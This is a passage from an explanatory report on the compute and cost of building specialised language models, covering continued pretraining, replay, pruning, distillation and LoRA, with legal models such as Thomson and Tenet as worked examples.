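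*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar problem in a much larger model. It compares two versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, saved after 2.3 trillion and 3 trillion tokens of pretraining. The later version was better before fine-tuning, but after both were fine-tuned to follow instructions, it did up to 3% worse on a test of that skill and about 2% worse on science questions. Smaller experiments in the paper suggest that as pretraining goes on, a change of the same size to the parameters destroys more of what the model knew.

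A model with 7 billion parameters showed no such drop when trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. But 3 trillion tokens is only about 430 per parameter for that model, compared with about 3,000 for the smaller one. Meta trained its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter, so a specialist who picks a small, heavily trained base model could run into the problem. A loss of 2% or 3% justifies comparing several base models, but hardly justifies giving up on pretrained ones.

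### Mixing the domain into pretraining

Developers usually make a specialised model by downloading a general model and fine-tuning it on domain text. In 2026, researchers tested an alternative called specialised pretraining, in which the developer mixes the domain text into pretraining from the start and then fine-tunes on it again. They call the belief that fine-tuning alone is the cheapest way to make a specialised model "the finetuner's fallacy".

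They pretrained models with a billion parameters on 200 billion tokens each. The domains were written music, chemistry and mathematical proofs, with about 300 million tokens of text for each. Depending on the run, domain text made up between 0.1% and 5% of the pretraining tokens, and at 5% the model went through it about 33 times. They pretrained comparison models on general text only. They then fine-tuned all the models on the domain text for as long as the loss on unseen domain text kept falling.

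| Domain | Reduction in final loss | Fewer pretraining tokens for the same loss | Share of the gap to a 3-billion-parameter model closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 0.8% | 1.40 times | 23% |
| Mathematical proofs | 1.5% | 1.56 times | 133% |
| Written music | 2.0% | 1.75 times | 81% |

The last column compares the specialised model with a general model three times its size that was also fine-tuned on the domain. A figure above 100% means the smaller model did better. Accuracy rose by up to 6 percentage points on a set of mathematics problems and up to 4 on a test of music theory, even though the reductions in loss look small.

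The gain comes mostly from less overfitting, which is when a model memorises its training examples. The models began to overfit after about five passes over the domain text in fine-tuning, but when that text was mixed with general text in pretraining, they could train on it dozens of times with much less harm, as in the German experiments by Sedova and colleagues. A model already trained on the domain also needs less fine-tuning and loses less general knowledge in the process.

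With only 3 million or 30 million tokens of music, the benefit of adding the music to pretraining shrank during long runs and could turn into a loss. For the 30-million-token set, adding it only in the last 20 billion tokens of pretraining worked better. The method helps most when the domain is rare in the general text. In an experiment on translating English into Japanese, the gain rose from about 2% to about 5% as the researchers cut Japanese from 10% of the general text to 0.1%.

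At least 95% of the pretraining text in the main experiments was general, so even these specialised models had broad training. The compute savings are also modest. Training a billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens costs $1,700, as in the first section, and needing 1.4 to 1.75 times fewer tokens would cut that to about $1,000 to $1,200. That helps a small developer, but it is far less than the hundredfold saving that a model covering one field in ten could offer in theory.

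The comparison also leaves out fine-tuning a free model such as Llama 3, which is what most firms would do. Its general models were pretrained on 200 billion tokens, while Llama 3 had 75 times as many and eight times the parameters. Beating a 3-billion-parameter model from the comparison doesn't show that a $1,700 model would beat a fine-tuned Llama. The paper's economic case rests on running costs. Specialised pretraining costs more at first than fine-tuning a model three times the size, and the smaller model makes up the difference after processing about a trillion tokens. A busy public service might process that many, but a law firm with fifty lawyers probably wouldn't.

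A developer who can't afford pretraining can still get some of the benefit by adding general text to fine-tuning. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, trained models of 150 million parameters with 4 million tokens from a target domain and up to 4 billion of general web text. Mixing fresh general text into fine-tuning gave the same loss as having between 1.09 and 1.87 times as much domain text, depending on the domain. When they fine-tuned Llama models with 8 billion parameters, this method raised success at navigating websites by 4.5%. Using general text for half of the fine-tuning steps doubles the length of the stage, but fine-tuning is usually short enough that this doesn't matter. Adding general text doesn't fully replace early exposure to the domain. In the music experiments, models that first met the music in fine-tuning still did worse than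 those that met it earlier, even when general text made up 10% or 20% of that stage.

### Cutting a narrow model out of a broad one

If a model needs broad training to learn a narrow skill, perhaps a developer could prune away what the skill doesn't need afterwards. Pruning means deleting parts of a trained model, from single parameters to whole layers, and then retraining what is left to recover lost performance. If a general model stored its legal knowledge in one place, extracting a small legal model would be easy.

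Michaud and colleagues found that skills can be hard to separate within a network. They trained parity networks on two unrelated families of tasks, then deleted as much of each network as they could while preserving its ability on the first family. In many networks, a little retraining restored some ability on the second, so the two must have shared parts. The degree of overlap depended on the random starting point. An extra training stage that pushed unneeded groups of parameters towards zero separated the skills in these small networks.

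They then tried pruning on real language models, with Python files as the narrow domain. They made small Python models in three ways: pruning Llama-3.2-1B and retraining it, training from scratch, and distillation from an 8-billion-parameter Llama (training a new model to imitate it). For a given size and amount of training data, pruning did much better than the other two. Michaud and colleagues call this tentative, because they didn't adjust the training settings for each model size and used a simple pruning method. They also didn't check how much the pruned models still knew about other subjects.

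After enough retraining, models that had lost random parts did about as well as models that had lost the parts that seemed least useful for Python. The method apparently didn't find a distinct part of the model for Python. Pruning may simply leave a good starting point for further training, with the model's general knowledge spread throughout it.

This leaves open whether a narrow model can ever be as strong as a general one. Michaud and colleagues suggest that a general model may be a large collection of separate skills, so a developer should in principle be able to extract the useful ones. They also describe another possibility, that the model's ability comes from a single algorithm it applies to everything, which may leave little to remove. Results so far are mixed. In *Pruning General Large Language Models into Customized Expert Models* (2025), a Llama model's average score on a group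 of domain tests fell from 59.8 to 53.2 after pruning. Older pruning methods lowered it to 34.5 or less.

Whether pruning saves compute depends on whether someone else has already trained the original model. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Small LLMs*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens of general text, cut it to roughly half its size and retrained it on 50 billion more. They compared it with models of the same reduced size trained from scratch, some on 50 billion tokens and some on all 250 billion. The table gives their results for removing whole layers, with compute calculated as 6ND.

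| How the developer gets a 4.5-billion-parameter model | Compute (FLOP) | Rent at $2 per chip-hour | Average test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train from scratch on 50 billion tokens | 1.4×10²¹ | $1,900 | 60.7% |
| Prune an 8-billion-parameter model that already exists, retrain on 50 billion | 1.4×10²¹ | $1,900 | 64.4% |
| Train from scratch on 250 billion tokens | 6.8×10²¹ | $9,600 | 66.2% |
| Train the 8-billion-parameter model first, then prune and retrain | 1.1×10²² | $15,600 | 64.4% |

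Pruning is worthwhile for someone who can download the large model, but if they have to train it first, the whole process uses more compute than training the small model directly and gives a worse result. Other ways of removing large parts gave mixed results. Models pruned by deleting individual parameters still scored about a point higher than models trained from scratch on all 250 billion tokens, but they run hardly any faster on ordinary hardware. The advantage shrank as Xu and colleagues deleted more parameters and was gone at about 81%, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to cut a very small specialist out of a very large model.

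### Learning from a larger model's predictions

In distillation, a small "student" model learns from the predictions of a "teacher", usually a larger model. Ordinary pretraining shows the model only the word that came next in the text. After "the court granted the", a teacher might instead give "motion" a 60% chance, "petition" 15% and "banana" almost none. Learning to match all these probabilities can teach the student more per token than seeing only the actual next word.

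Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, measured when this is worth the cost, using students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. Their cost formula, in simplified form, is:

C ≈ 6 N_S D_S + 2 N_T D_S + 6 N_T D_T

N_S and N_T are the parameter counts of the student and the teacher, and D_S and D_T are the numbers of tokens they train on. The first term is the compute used to train the student, the second is the compute used to get the teacher's predictions, and the third is the compute used to train the teacher.

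If a developer distils an 8-billion-parameter Llama model into a 1-billion-parameter student using 200 billion tokens, training the student takes 1.2×10²¹ FLOP. Generating the teacher's predictions takes another 3.2×10²¹ FLOP, which raises the cost from $1,700 to about $6,300. Meta used about 160 times as much compute to train the Llama model as the developer uses for the whole distillation.

Busbridge and colleagues found that if a developer has to train a teacher for just one student, training the student directly is always a better use of the compute. Distillation is better only if the teacher already exists or has other uses, and only up to a threshold of compute that rises with the size of the student. Beyond that threshold, ordinary training catches up. They measured this on general English text, so the threshold could be different for a narrow domain, especially one with little text.

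The compute used to train a teacher matters less when many developers share the teacher. If 600 developers each trained a billion-parameter student from the same Llama model, each developer's share of the compute used to train Llama would be about equal to the compute needed to train one student. This would suit separate development well, since one public teacher could serve hundreds of hospitals, courts and universities.

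The teacher may not need to be a frontier model, either. Busbridge and colleagues found that a better teacher helps only up to a point, after which the student can no longer imitate it well and gets worse. When they counted all the compute, including the teacher's, the best teacher was only slightly larger than the student. A university consortium could afford a general model of that size, so training a specialist model from a teacher would not necessarily mean depending on the largest AI companies.

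## Continued pretraining of a general model on domain text

In continued pretraining, a developer keeps training a general model on text from one field, whereas distillation uses the general model to teach a new one. The compute for this further training is still C ≈ 6ND, where D counts only the new tokens.

### The procedure

Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Replay on Demand*, describe how they did this for law. Some of them work at Thomson Reuters. Their procedure has five steps:

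1. Choose an open-weight base model that fits on the developer's machines. Thede and colleagues used Nvidia's Nemotron with 12 billion parameters and, in separate runs, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 with 9 billion.
2. Collect text from the domain and hold some back for testing. They had about 5 billion tokens of legal text, mostly case law, and held back 1%.
3. Raise the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters. Developers lower it towards the end of pretraining, so an adapter has to raise it again before the model can learn much.
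4. Mix in general text so that the model doesn't lose what it already knows. Researchers call this replay.
5. Stop when the loss on the held-back text levels off. For Thede and colleagues this took about two passes through the legal text. They then lowered the learning rate again over another half a pass.

The run on the 12-billion-parameter model used about 12 billion tokens and 8.6×10²⁰ FLOP. The eight-H100 server would finish it in three days for $1,200.

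Restarting the learning rate makes domain text less effective. Kotha and Liang compared the usual restart with one continuous schedule, in which the model sees the domain text just before the final reduction in learning rate. In their small models, switching to the continuous schedule helped as much as having 2.8 to 9.9 times as much domain text. They ask developers to publish a copy of each model from before that reduction, along with the running averages that the training software uses to set each update. Without such a copy, someone adapting an open-weight model is at a disadvantage to the firm that trained it.

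*Learning Dynamics in Continual Pre-Training for Large Language Models* (2025) gives a formula that predicts the loss at any training step from the learning-rate schedule and how much the new text differs from the original training text. A developer can use it to compare schedules before paying for a run, even if the base model's training details are secret.

### The Portuguese exam experiment

Malaquias Junior and colleagues built their 8.4-billion-token corpus of legal web pages to test whether filtering for a domain is worthwhile when compute is limited. They picked the pages with classifiers trained on GPT-4o's scores for a small sample. The experiment also used their medical and accounting corpora, which are the same size. They started from Qwen2.5, an older open-weight model family from Alibaba, at 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

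Every model then trained on 58.7 billion tokens, which meant one pass through the unfiltered Portuguese pages or seven passes through a filtered corpus. Training four model sizes on four corpora took 16 runs, on chips that Google provided through a grant.

The tests were three Brazilian multiple-choice exams: the bar exam (478 questions from 2023 and 2024), the exam for doctors who trained abroad (368 questions) and the accountants' qualifying exam. Malaquias Junior and colleagues measured perplexity rather than the number of right answers. Perplexity here is one divided by the probability that the model gives to the right letter, so the score is 1 if the model is certain and right, and 4 if it guesses evenly among four options.

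The researchers expected specialisation to matter less in larger models, which have room for both legal and general knowledge. But the legal models beat the general ones on the bar exam at every size. With 14 billion parameters, the legal model reached its best score after 12.6 billion tokens. The general model took 4.3 times as many tokens to reach its own best score, which was worse. With 1.5 billion parameters, the general model took only 1.6 times as many.

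Both models in each comparison started from the same pretrained base model, so the 4.3-fold saving is relative to continued pretraining on general Portuguese, not to training a model from scratch.

The rise from 1.6 to 4.3 is also weaker evidence than it looks. At both sizes the general model did best at about 54 billion tokens, close to the end of the run, so it might have kept improving with more text. The ratio rose only because the larger legal model peaked earlier, after one and a half passes through the corpus at 14 billion parameters, compared with four at 1.5 billion. Either faster learning or earlier memorisation of the repeated pages could explain this. Sedova and colleagues found that larger models overfit sooner, though they reach a lower loss before they do. Malaquias Junior and colleagues also chose each model's best point using the same exam questions that they report results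 for, and their trend is based on only four sizes.

The 4.3-fold figure comes only from law. The specialised models also beat the general ones on the medicine and accounting exams, despite looser filters for those subjects, and the gap seemed to widen as the models grew. Malaquias Junior and colleagues suspect the gap would stay constant, as it did in law, if there were more medical and accounting pages to choose from.

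The filtered models' advantage on legal questions seems to come from the subject matter of their training pages, not from better writing, which would have helped on any exam. In a test on 1,527 questions from Brazilian exams in other subjects, the models trained on unfiltered pages did better.

The researchers also measured forgetting, using 4,688 school and college questions in English, probably the main language of Qwen2.5's original training. At larger model sizes, the legal models did better than the general ones on this test too, probably because they reached their best point after fewer training steps and had less time to forget. A general model stopped equally early might have forgotten just as little, but the researchers compared each model only at its best point.

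### Forgetting and replay

The legal models in that experiment trained on legal pages alone. Longer or more intensive training without replay can do a lot of damage to a model's general abilities. Thede and colleagues adapted several models to German and measured the rise in their loss on general text and the fall in their average accuracy on tests of knowledge, reasoning, common sense and languages. For each model, both runs used the same total number of tokens.

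| Base model | General text in the mixture | Loss on German | Rise in loss on general text | Fall in test accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion parameters | None | 1.793 | 0.419 | 10.8 |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion parameters | 32% | 1.807 | 0.019 | 3.9 |
| Nemotron, 30 billion parameters | None | 1.812 | 0.437 | 5.0 |
| Nemotron, 30 billion parameters | 32% | 1.818 | 0.130 | 2.3 |
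| Qwen3.5, 35 billion parameters | None | 1.777 | 0.483 | 9.1 |
| Qwen3.5, 35 billion parameters | 32% | 1.753 | 0.027 | 4.4 |

Giving up nearly a third of the German text hardly affected the loss on German, and the largest model even improved. Thede and colleagues did each run only once, so the small differences in German loss mean little, but the differences in forgetting are too large to be noise.

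Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, fitted a formula for forgetting to 1,500 runs on 12 domains:

Rise in general loss = A × D^β / ((1 + B × p) × N)^α + E

D is the amount of domain text, N is the number of parameters and p is the share of general text in the mixture. The other letters are constants that differ by domain. Since p multiplies N, adding general text reduces forgetting as a larger model would. For American legal text, B was 263 and α was 0.78. A model trained on a mixture with 1% general text therefore forgets as much as one 3.6 times as large trained only on legal text. This cuts the first term by 63%, and 5% general text cuts it by 87%. β was 0.36, so ten times as much legal text more than doubles that term.

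Bethune and colleagues conclude that 1% general text is enough, but Thede and colleagues needed far more. Their legal version of Nemotron still lost 6.7 points of accuracy with 10% general text. Bethune and colleagues' models had at most 1.27 billion parameters and trained on at most 30 million tokens of domain text, at a thirtieth of the peak pretraining learning rate. Their 1% may not be enough when training on billions of tokens at a higher learning rate.

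Thede and colleagues also developed a way to set the share of general text automatically. At each step, the software compares the model's loss on candidate blocks of text with that of a reference model. For legal text, the reference is a model already fully trained on law, so the difference measures what is left to learn. For general text, it is the original base model, so the difference measures what has been forgotten. The model then trains on the half of the candidates with the largest differences. General text was almost absent at first but made up 19% to 32% of the mixture by the end. In the legal Nemotron run, accuracy fell by 4.9 points with this method and 6.7 points with a fixed 10% share, at the same loss on legal text.

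The method takes nearly three times the compute of one fixed-share run, about the same as trying three fixed shares and keeping the best. Scoring twice as much text as the model trains on adds two thirds to the training compute, and training the legal reference model takes another full run. Thede and colleagues found that a small model can do the selecting for a larger one, which would remove most of the extra compute.

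Replay also requires general text that resembles the base model's training data. Nvidia publishes much of Nemotron's training data, but Alibaba doesn't publish Qwen3.5's, so Thede and colleagues used Nvidia's text for both models. The substitute kept Qwen's general loss low but protected its reasoning less well. Anyone adapting a model therefore benefits from open training data as well as open parameters.

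### Predicting the best mixture

Trying every possible share of domain text at full size would cost many times more than the final run. Que, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *D-CPT Law*, proposed fitting a formula to small runs instead:

L = E + A/N^α + B × r^η/D^β + C/(r + ε)^γ

D is the number of training tokens and r is the share that comes from the domain. The last term penalises too little domain text, and ε is a small number that keeps that term finite when r is zero. The factor r^η makes extra training more valuable when the domain's share is large. At any fixed share, the formula reduces to the Chinchilla one. Que and colleagues fitted it separately for general text, with r as the general share, so that a developer can see how much each mixture improves the model in the domain and worsens it elsewhere.

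The experiments covered Qwen1.5 models with 0.5, 1.8 and 4 billion parameters, nine mixtures of general and domain text, and six domains, including law and medicine. In one test, the formula predicted that a mixture with 92.4% chemistry text would give the 1.8-billion-parameter model the lowest chemistry loss over 10 billion tokens without raising its general loss by more than 3%. Training on that mixture raised general loss from 2.860 to 2.945, just within the limit.

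Another test limited written music to 5 billion tokens but left general text unlimited. The formula gave a music share of 73.2%, which had the lowest loss of the ten shares tested, at 0.731. At 20% music the loss was 0.749, even though using all the music at that share takes nearly four times as many tokens in total. Any share from 50% to 80% came within 2% of the best loss, so a small developer who makes a sensible guess can get a similar result.

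These shares are much higher than the 2% to 10% of German that worked best for Sedova and colleagues with their smallest corpus. Their models started from random parameters and had to learn everything from the mixture. Que and colleagues started from models already pretrained on general text, and also had far more domain text.

A developer also has to decide which domain text to include. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Perplexity-Aware Data Scaling Law*, predict this from the base model's perplexity on each piece of text, measured before training. For ordinary text, perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between. Text with very low perplexity teaches the model little, and text with very high perplexity is often noise. Their formula is:

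L = E + K/(Q × D^α)

K and α are fitted constants, and Q measures how useful the text is. Q depends on the mean and variance of the perplexities, and on how the two interact. Liu, Zhu and colleagues fitted the formula to samples of medical papers, found the mean and variance that gave the lowest predicted loss, and assembled a training set to match.

They tested this on Qwen3 with 14 billion parameters. Its average score on ten medical tests was 69.3 before training, 71.3 after training on randomly chosen medical text and 72.5 after training on the selected text. About four-fifths of the advantage over random selection came from two of the ten tests. On one of these, the scores of 57.89% and 63.16% match 11 and 12 right answers out of 19, so the gain could come from a single question. On the other eight tests, selection added about 0.3 points on average. Scores on general tests hardly changed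 with either method. The formula may help a developer who has more domain text than they can train on, but the benefit so far is small, and the formula doesn't give the ratio of domain to general text.

### Two ways to count the compute

All these methods start from a base model that someone has already trained. Alibaba's Qwen team says the 14B version of Qwen2.5 has 14.7 billion parameters. *A Comparative Study of Specialized LLMs as Dense Retrievers* (2025) puts the Qwen2.5 family's pretraining data at 18 trillion tokens. If the 14B model was trained on all of it once, pretraining took 1.6×10²⁴ FLOP. The table compares this with the legal experiment.

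| Training | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Time on the server | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining the base | 18 trillion | 1.6×10²⁴ | 16 years | $2.2 million |
| General Portuguese, up to the best point | 54 billion | 4.8×10²¹ | 17 days | $6,600 |
| Legal pages, up to the best point | 12.6 billion | 1.1×10²¹ | 4 days | $1,500 |
| Legal pages, full run | 58.7 billion | 5.2×10²¹ | 19 days | $7,200 |

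The 4.3-fold saving applies to a stage that made up only 0.3% of the total compute. Choosing legal pages over general ones reduced that total, which includes training the base model, by 0.23%.

For an organisation that can download Qwen2.5, the relevant figure is the marginal cost, or what it has to spend itself. Alibaba has already done the pretraining, and one more law firm using the model doesn't add to it. The firm would pay somewhere between $1,500 and $7,200, since it has to train past the best point to recognise it. It would also pay for experiments. The 16 runs by Malaquias Junior and colleagues took about 3.6×10²² FLOP in total, or $50,000 of server time, which many organisations could still afford. With a common training set-up, training the 14B model takes about 235 of the server's 640 gigabytes of memory, plus working space, so the job doesn't need a network of machines. Judged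 by marginal cost, adaptation makes separate development practical for thousands of organisations.

Total training compute, including the base model's, is the right figure for judging whether a narrow field needs little compute, because the legal model's bar exam score also depends on 18 trillion tokens of general training. It also matters for whether specialised models could exist without large developers. Lawmakers face the same choice when they decide whether a compute threshold for an adapted model should count the compute used to train its base.

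If everyone counts only marginal costs, nobody counts the base at all. As with a shared teacher in distillation, each of k organisations adapting the same base could instead count:

C_base/k + C_adaptation

For the legal run, the two terms are equal when k is about 1,400. A thousand organisations that each did such a run would use 2.7×10²⁴ FLOP in total, including pretraining the shared base once. If each pretrained its own base, they would use nearly 600 times as much. The saving comes from sharing a general model rather than from specialising in one domain, and it would be just as large if the organisations continued training on equally small amounts of general text.

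Adaptation can also be a substantial share of total training. Qwen trained Qwen2.5-Coder, the programming version of the same family, on 5.5 trillion tokens, 31% as many as in the original pretraining. For the 14B model, this would cost about $670,000 on the server. Programming, unlike Portuguese law, has enough text to make such a run useful.

In at least one case, specialising saved a lot of compute even with the base model's training included. Malaquias Junior and colleagues cite Meta's Code Llama, which is the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 trained on another 500 billion tokens of code. It matched the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on programming tests. Meta trained both Llama 2 models on 2 trillion tokens, so Code Llama took about 1.05×10²³ FLOP in total, and the larger Llama 2 took 8.4×10²³. For someone who only wants a programming model, that is an eightfold saving. However, general pretraining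 still made up 80% of Code Llama's compute, and the larger Llama 2 can do much more than write code.

If companies stopped releasing open-weight models, developers who adapt them could keep using the old ones, which would fall further behind each year, or form a consortium to train their own base. Training one the size of Qwen2.5's 14B model would cost $2.2 million. Split among 1,400 law firms, that is about $1,600 each, roughly what each would pay for the legal run itself. Staff, data and failed runs would cost extra, and the resulting base would be comparable to one that Alibaba released for free in 2024.

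## What firms and language communities pay to adapt an open model

The Portuguese legal models cost a few thousand dollars each to train, but they only had to answer multiple-choice questions. In August 2026, two companies described how they built models that draft documents and do research for practising lawyers. Thomson Reuters, working with Imperial College London, adapted two of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models to make Thomson. Harvey, a start-up that sells AI tools to law firms, adapted Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to make Tenet. Each company published results for its own product and wrote some of the tests itself.

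### Thomson's final run

Chen, Parker and colleagues, in *Thomson*, describe a large model and a small one. The large one starts from a Qwen3.5 model with 397 billion parameters, of which 17 billion are active on any one token. They changed the model in four stages:

1. Adjust how it answers politically contested questions, by editing the parameters directly and then training briefly on pairs of better and worse answers.
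2. Continue pretraining on 200 billion tokens. About a third is the company's own documents, a third is rewritten versions of them that another model produced, and a third is general text for replay.
3. Train on a much larger set of answer pairs, which raises the probability of the better answer in each pair relative to the worse one.
4. Use reinforcement learning, first on short tasks and then on long ones in which the model searches legal databases and writes a report.

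The reported cost of the final run, which covers stages 2 to 4, is under $450,000. That works out to at most $5.12 per hour for each B200, Nvidia's successor to the H100.

| Stage | Days | Chip-hours | Cost at $5.12 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining | 11.8 | 36,300 | $186,000 |
| Training on answer pairs | 0.7 | 1,000 | $5,000 |
| Reinforcement learning, short tasks | 2.7 | 15,400 | $79,000 |
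| Reinforcement learning, long tasks | 5.7 | 35,100 | $180,000 |
| Total | 20.9 | 87,800 | $450,000 |

More than half of the chip-hours went on reinforcement learning, so a budget based only on continued pretraining would be far too low.

The formula C ≈ 6ND also underestimates the cost of continued pretraining. With 17 billion active parameters and 200 billion tokens, it gives 2×10²² FLOP, or $29,000 on the eight-H100 server. Chen and colleagues report 2.5×10²³ FLOP, twelve times as much, because they multiply the chips' peak speed by the running time and an assumed utilisation of 85%. A well-run job normally achieves about half that utilisation in useful arithmetic, so the 85% probably measures how much of the time the chips were busy. The formula's figure implies that they did useful arithmetic at only about 7% of their peak speed. Models that use a fraction of their parameters on each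 token are hard to run efficiently, since the chips spend a lot of time passing data between the model's parts. The choice of counting method could also matter legally in the European Union, which compares the compute used to adapt a model with a third of the compute used to train the base model.

Continued pretraining on documents at first badly eroded the base model's ability to follow instructions and use tools. Chen and colleagues tried lowering the learning rate, training on fewer tokens or updating fewer parameters. Each method reduced the forgetting, but the model also learned less about the domain. After the later stages of training, none of these models was better than one that had skipped continued pretraining.

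They solved the problem by training hard and then averaging the new model with the old one:

W = W_old + λ × (W_new − W_old)

W stands for the parameters, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the change to keep. Strong training followed by a small λ gave better results on both legal and general tests than gentle training. Averaging two sets of parameters takes almost no compute, but finding good settings takes more. The search covered four learning rates and four amounts of text, from 20 to 200 billion tokens. If each combination was a separate training run, the search used about seven times as many tokens as the final run.

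### What the training improved

The table compares the large Thomson model with its base model and with GLM-5.2, a newer open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Chen and colleagues tested GLM-5.2 without adapting it.

| Average score (%) | Qwen3.5 before | Thomson after | GLM-5.2, not adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 73.3 | 78.4 | 78.1 |
| Tax | 81.9 | 85.1 | 84.6 |
| Journalism | 77.2 | 80.9 | 79.0 |
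| General abilities | 73.5 | 76.7 | 75.9 |
| Safety and values | 71.4 | 83.6 | 78.3 |

The legal gains were uneven. The model's score rose from 70.6 to 85.7 on Harvey's public benchmark of long legal tasks and from 40.9 to 56.3 on a test of finding errors in contracts. It fell slightly, from 83.5 to 82.9, on multiple-choice questions from law schools. Training seems to have taught the model more about how to do legal work than about the law tested in exams.

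Most of the improvement in general abilities, which surprised Chen and colleagues, came from a single category, working with long documents, where the base model scored 53.0 and Thomson 75.3. The model already scored 74.6 after only the first stage, before any training on legal documents. Coding fell from 43.9 to 39.9. The results are good evidence that a developer can avoid severe forgetting, but they only weakly support the claim that legal training improves a model's other skills.

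The company also ran a blind comparison in which 35 attorney editors wrote 3,035 questions and chose between two anonymous answers, one from Thomson and one from a recent OpenAI or Anthropic model. On legal questions, they preferred Thomson's answer in 54% to 64% of comparisons, depending on the rival, and the rival's in 26% to 33%. The editors rated the answers about equally sound legally but found Thomson's more complete. Thomson could search the company's licensed legal databases, while the others had only the web, so the comparison can't show how much the training contributed. A further test makes the effects of training and search harder to separate. On legal questions, the editors preferred the full system to the Thomson model alone by only 41% to 40%, but preferred it to a version that could search only news by 57% to 24%.

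The smaller Thomson model may matter more for separate development. It has 35 billion parameters, and its final run took 35,200 chip-hours, or about $180,000 at the same price. Its legal average was 75.2, compared with 72.7 for its base model and 73.3 for the unadapted Qwen3.5 model, which is eleven times larger. The small model fits easily on one eight-chip server, and Thomson Reuters has released its parameters.

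### The other $39.5 million

Chen and colleagues estimate that developing Thomson cost about $40 million, including staff, computing, experts and outside companies. The final run accounted for about 1% of that. The company spent most of the money on research and engineering it can reuse, over a longer period than the three months it took to develop these two models.

Failed and exploratory runs explain only part of the difference. The team had at most 368 chips. Running all of them for three months at $5.12 per chip-hour would have cost $4.1 million, nine times the cost of the final run. Earlier computing would add to that, but people and data probably account for most of the remainder. The technical team had up to three dozen engineers and scientists. Legal experts wrote questions, corrected answers and drew up marking criteria. Experts curated more than 11,000 items for the company's internal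 tests alone.

Small-scale experiments save less than a developer might hope. Chen and colleagues tried many mixtures for the answer-pair stage on the 35-billion-parameter model, then moved the best one to the large model. It did worse there than a mixture chosen by hand, so the team had to keep searching at full size, and the mixture it finally chose beat both.

Moving data can cost more than training on it. Thomson Reuters kept its data with one cloud provider, which charges for data that leaves its network, and rented chips from others. Its engineers stored copies of the data next to the chips and estimate that this avoided over $1.4 million in fees in about six months, three times the cost of the final training run.

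According to Chen and colleagues, the main limit was how many connected machines they could rent at a single site. Machines spread across several regions were no substitute, so the team moved between providers and regions several times to find enough in one place. Adapting a model of this size therefore lets one more company train its own, but it still requires a data centre.

Few law firms could spend $40 million, but a supplier can spread the cost across many customers. Harvey serves 1,300 institutions, according to 新智元's *叛变！OpenAI亲儿子竟然选了Kimi K3* (2026), so an equal share of $40 million would be about $31,000. At this level of quality, it makes more economic sense for a few dozen specialist suppliers to train models than for thousands of firms to each train their own.

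### Tenet and low-rank adaptation

Thomson Reuters updated every parameter of its base model. Harvey used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the base unchanged and trains a much smaller set of extra parameters.

Most of a language model's parameters sit in large tables of numbers called matrices. If a matrix W has d rows and k columns, LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices to it:

W' = W + B × A

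B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The developer chooses r, called the rank, and trains only A and B, which takes r × (d + k) parameters instead of d × k. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, full training adjusts 16.8 million parameters, while LoRA with a rank of 64, as Harvey used, adjusts about 524,000, or 3%. LoRA is less flexible than full training because the product of two thin matrices can make only a limited range of changes to W.

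LoRA saves more memory than arithmetic. The model still processes every token with all the parameters it would normally use, and the training software still traces errors back through them. The software only skips calculating changes to the frozen weights, W, so the compute falls from about six operations per parameter per token to a little over four. But full training needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, mostly for the running averages and other numbers that the software keeps for each one, while a frozen parameter needs two bytes or fewer.

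This difference is very large for Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters according to 新智元. Full training would need about 45 terabytes of memory, or 70 of the eight-H100 servers, before any working space. Harvey had about 150 B300s, a newer Nvidia chip with 288 gigabytes of memory each. Their combined 43 terabytes would have been too little for full training, but LoRA made the job fit. If the 3% held for every matrix in the model, LoRA would still add more than 80 billion parameters.

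LoRA reduces the cost of fine-tuning a very large model but does little to reduce the cost of keeping the frozen base in memory. At two bytes per parameter, the base takes 5.6 terabytes, which fills nine eight-H100 servers. Renting those for a year costs about $1.3 million, whether or not the owner trains anything. Compressing each parameter to half a byte would cut this to three servers and about $420,000.

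### Training on graded legal work

Harvey trained Tenet entirely with reinforcement learning, on about 1,750 tasks. In each task, the model gets a short request of the kind a partner might send, a folder of client documents, and tools for searching and writing. Another model then grades the work against an expert's list of criteria, which averages about 50 per task. The score combines the share of criteria met and the number of legal issues resolved, with a bonus for perfect work.

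The model attempts each task eight times. The training software compares each attempt's score with the others:

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose four attempts at a task score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.22. Each attempt's advantage is its score minus the average, divided by the standard deviation, which gives −1.3, −0.4, 0.4 and 1.3. Training makes the choices in the better attempts more likely and those in the worse attempts less likely. If all the attempts get the same score, the model learns nothing from the task, so tasks that are far too easy or too hard waste compute. Chen and colleagues used the same method.

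Grading, like checking synthetic text, is harder in law than in programming. Chen and colleagues point out that a model can't reliably grade the correctness of legal advice without access to documents, so some of their criteria assess only the quality of the reasoning. They used other graders to check each claim against the document it cites. During training of the small model, the share of claims that the cited sources fully supported rose from 47% to 65%, while the share with no citation fell from 13% to about 1%. Better citations make an answer easier to check, though a model could still choose the wrong precedent and describe it accurately.

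Harvey doesn't say what its two months of training cost. If all 150 chips ran throughout, they did about 216,000 chip-hours, or $1.1 million at the Thomson price, though B300s probably cost more. Writing the tasks could have cost about as much. If each of the 1,750 tasks took a lawyer five hours at $100 an hour, the total would be $875,000. The true figure could be much lower, since Harvey also used synthetic data, or much higher, since experienced lawyers charge far more than that.

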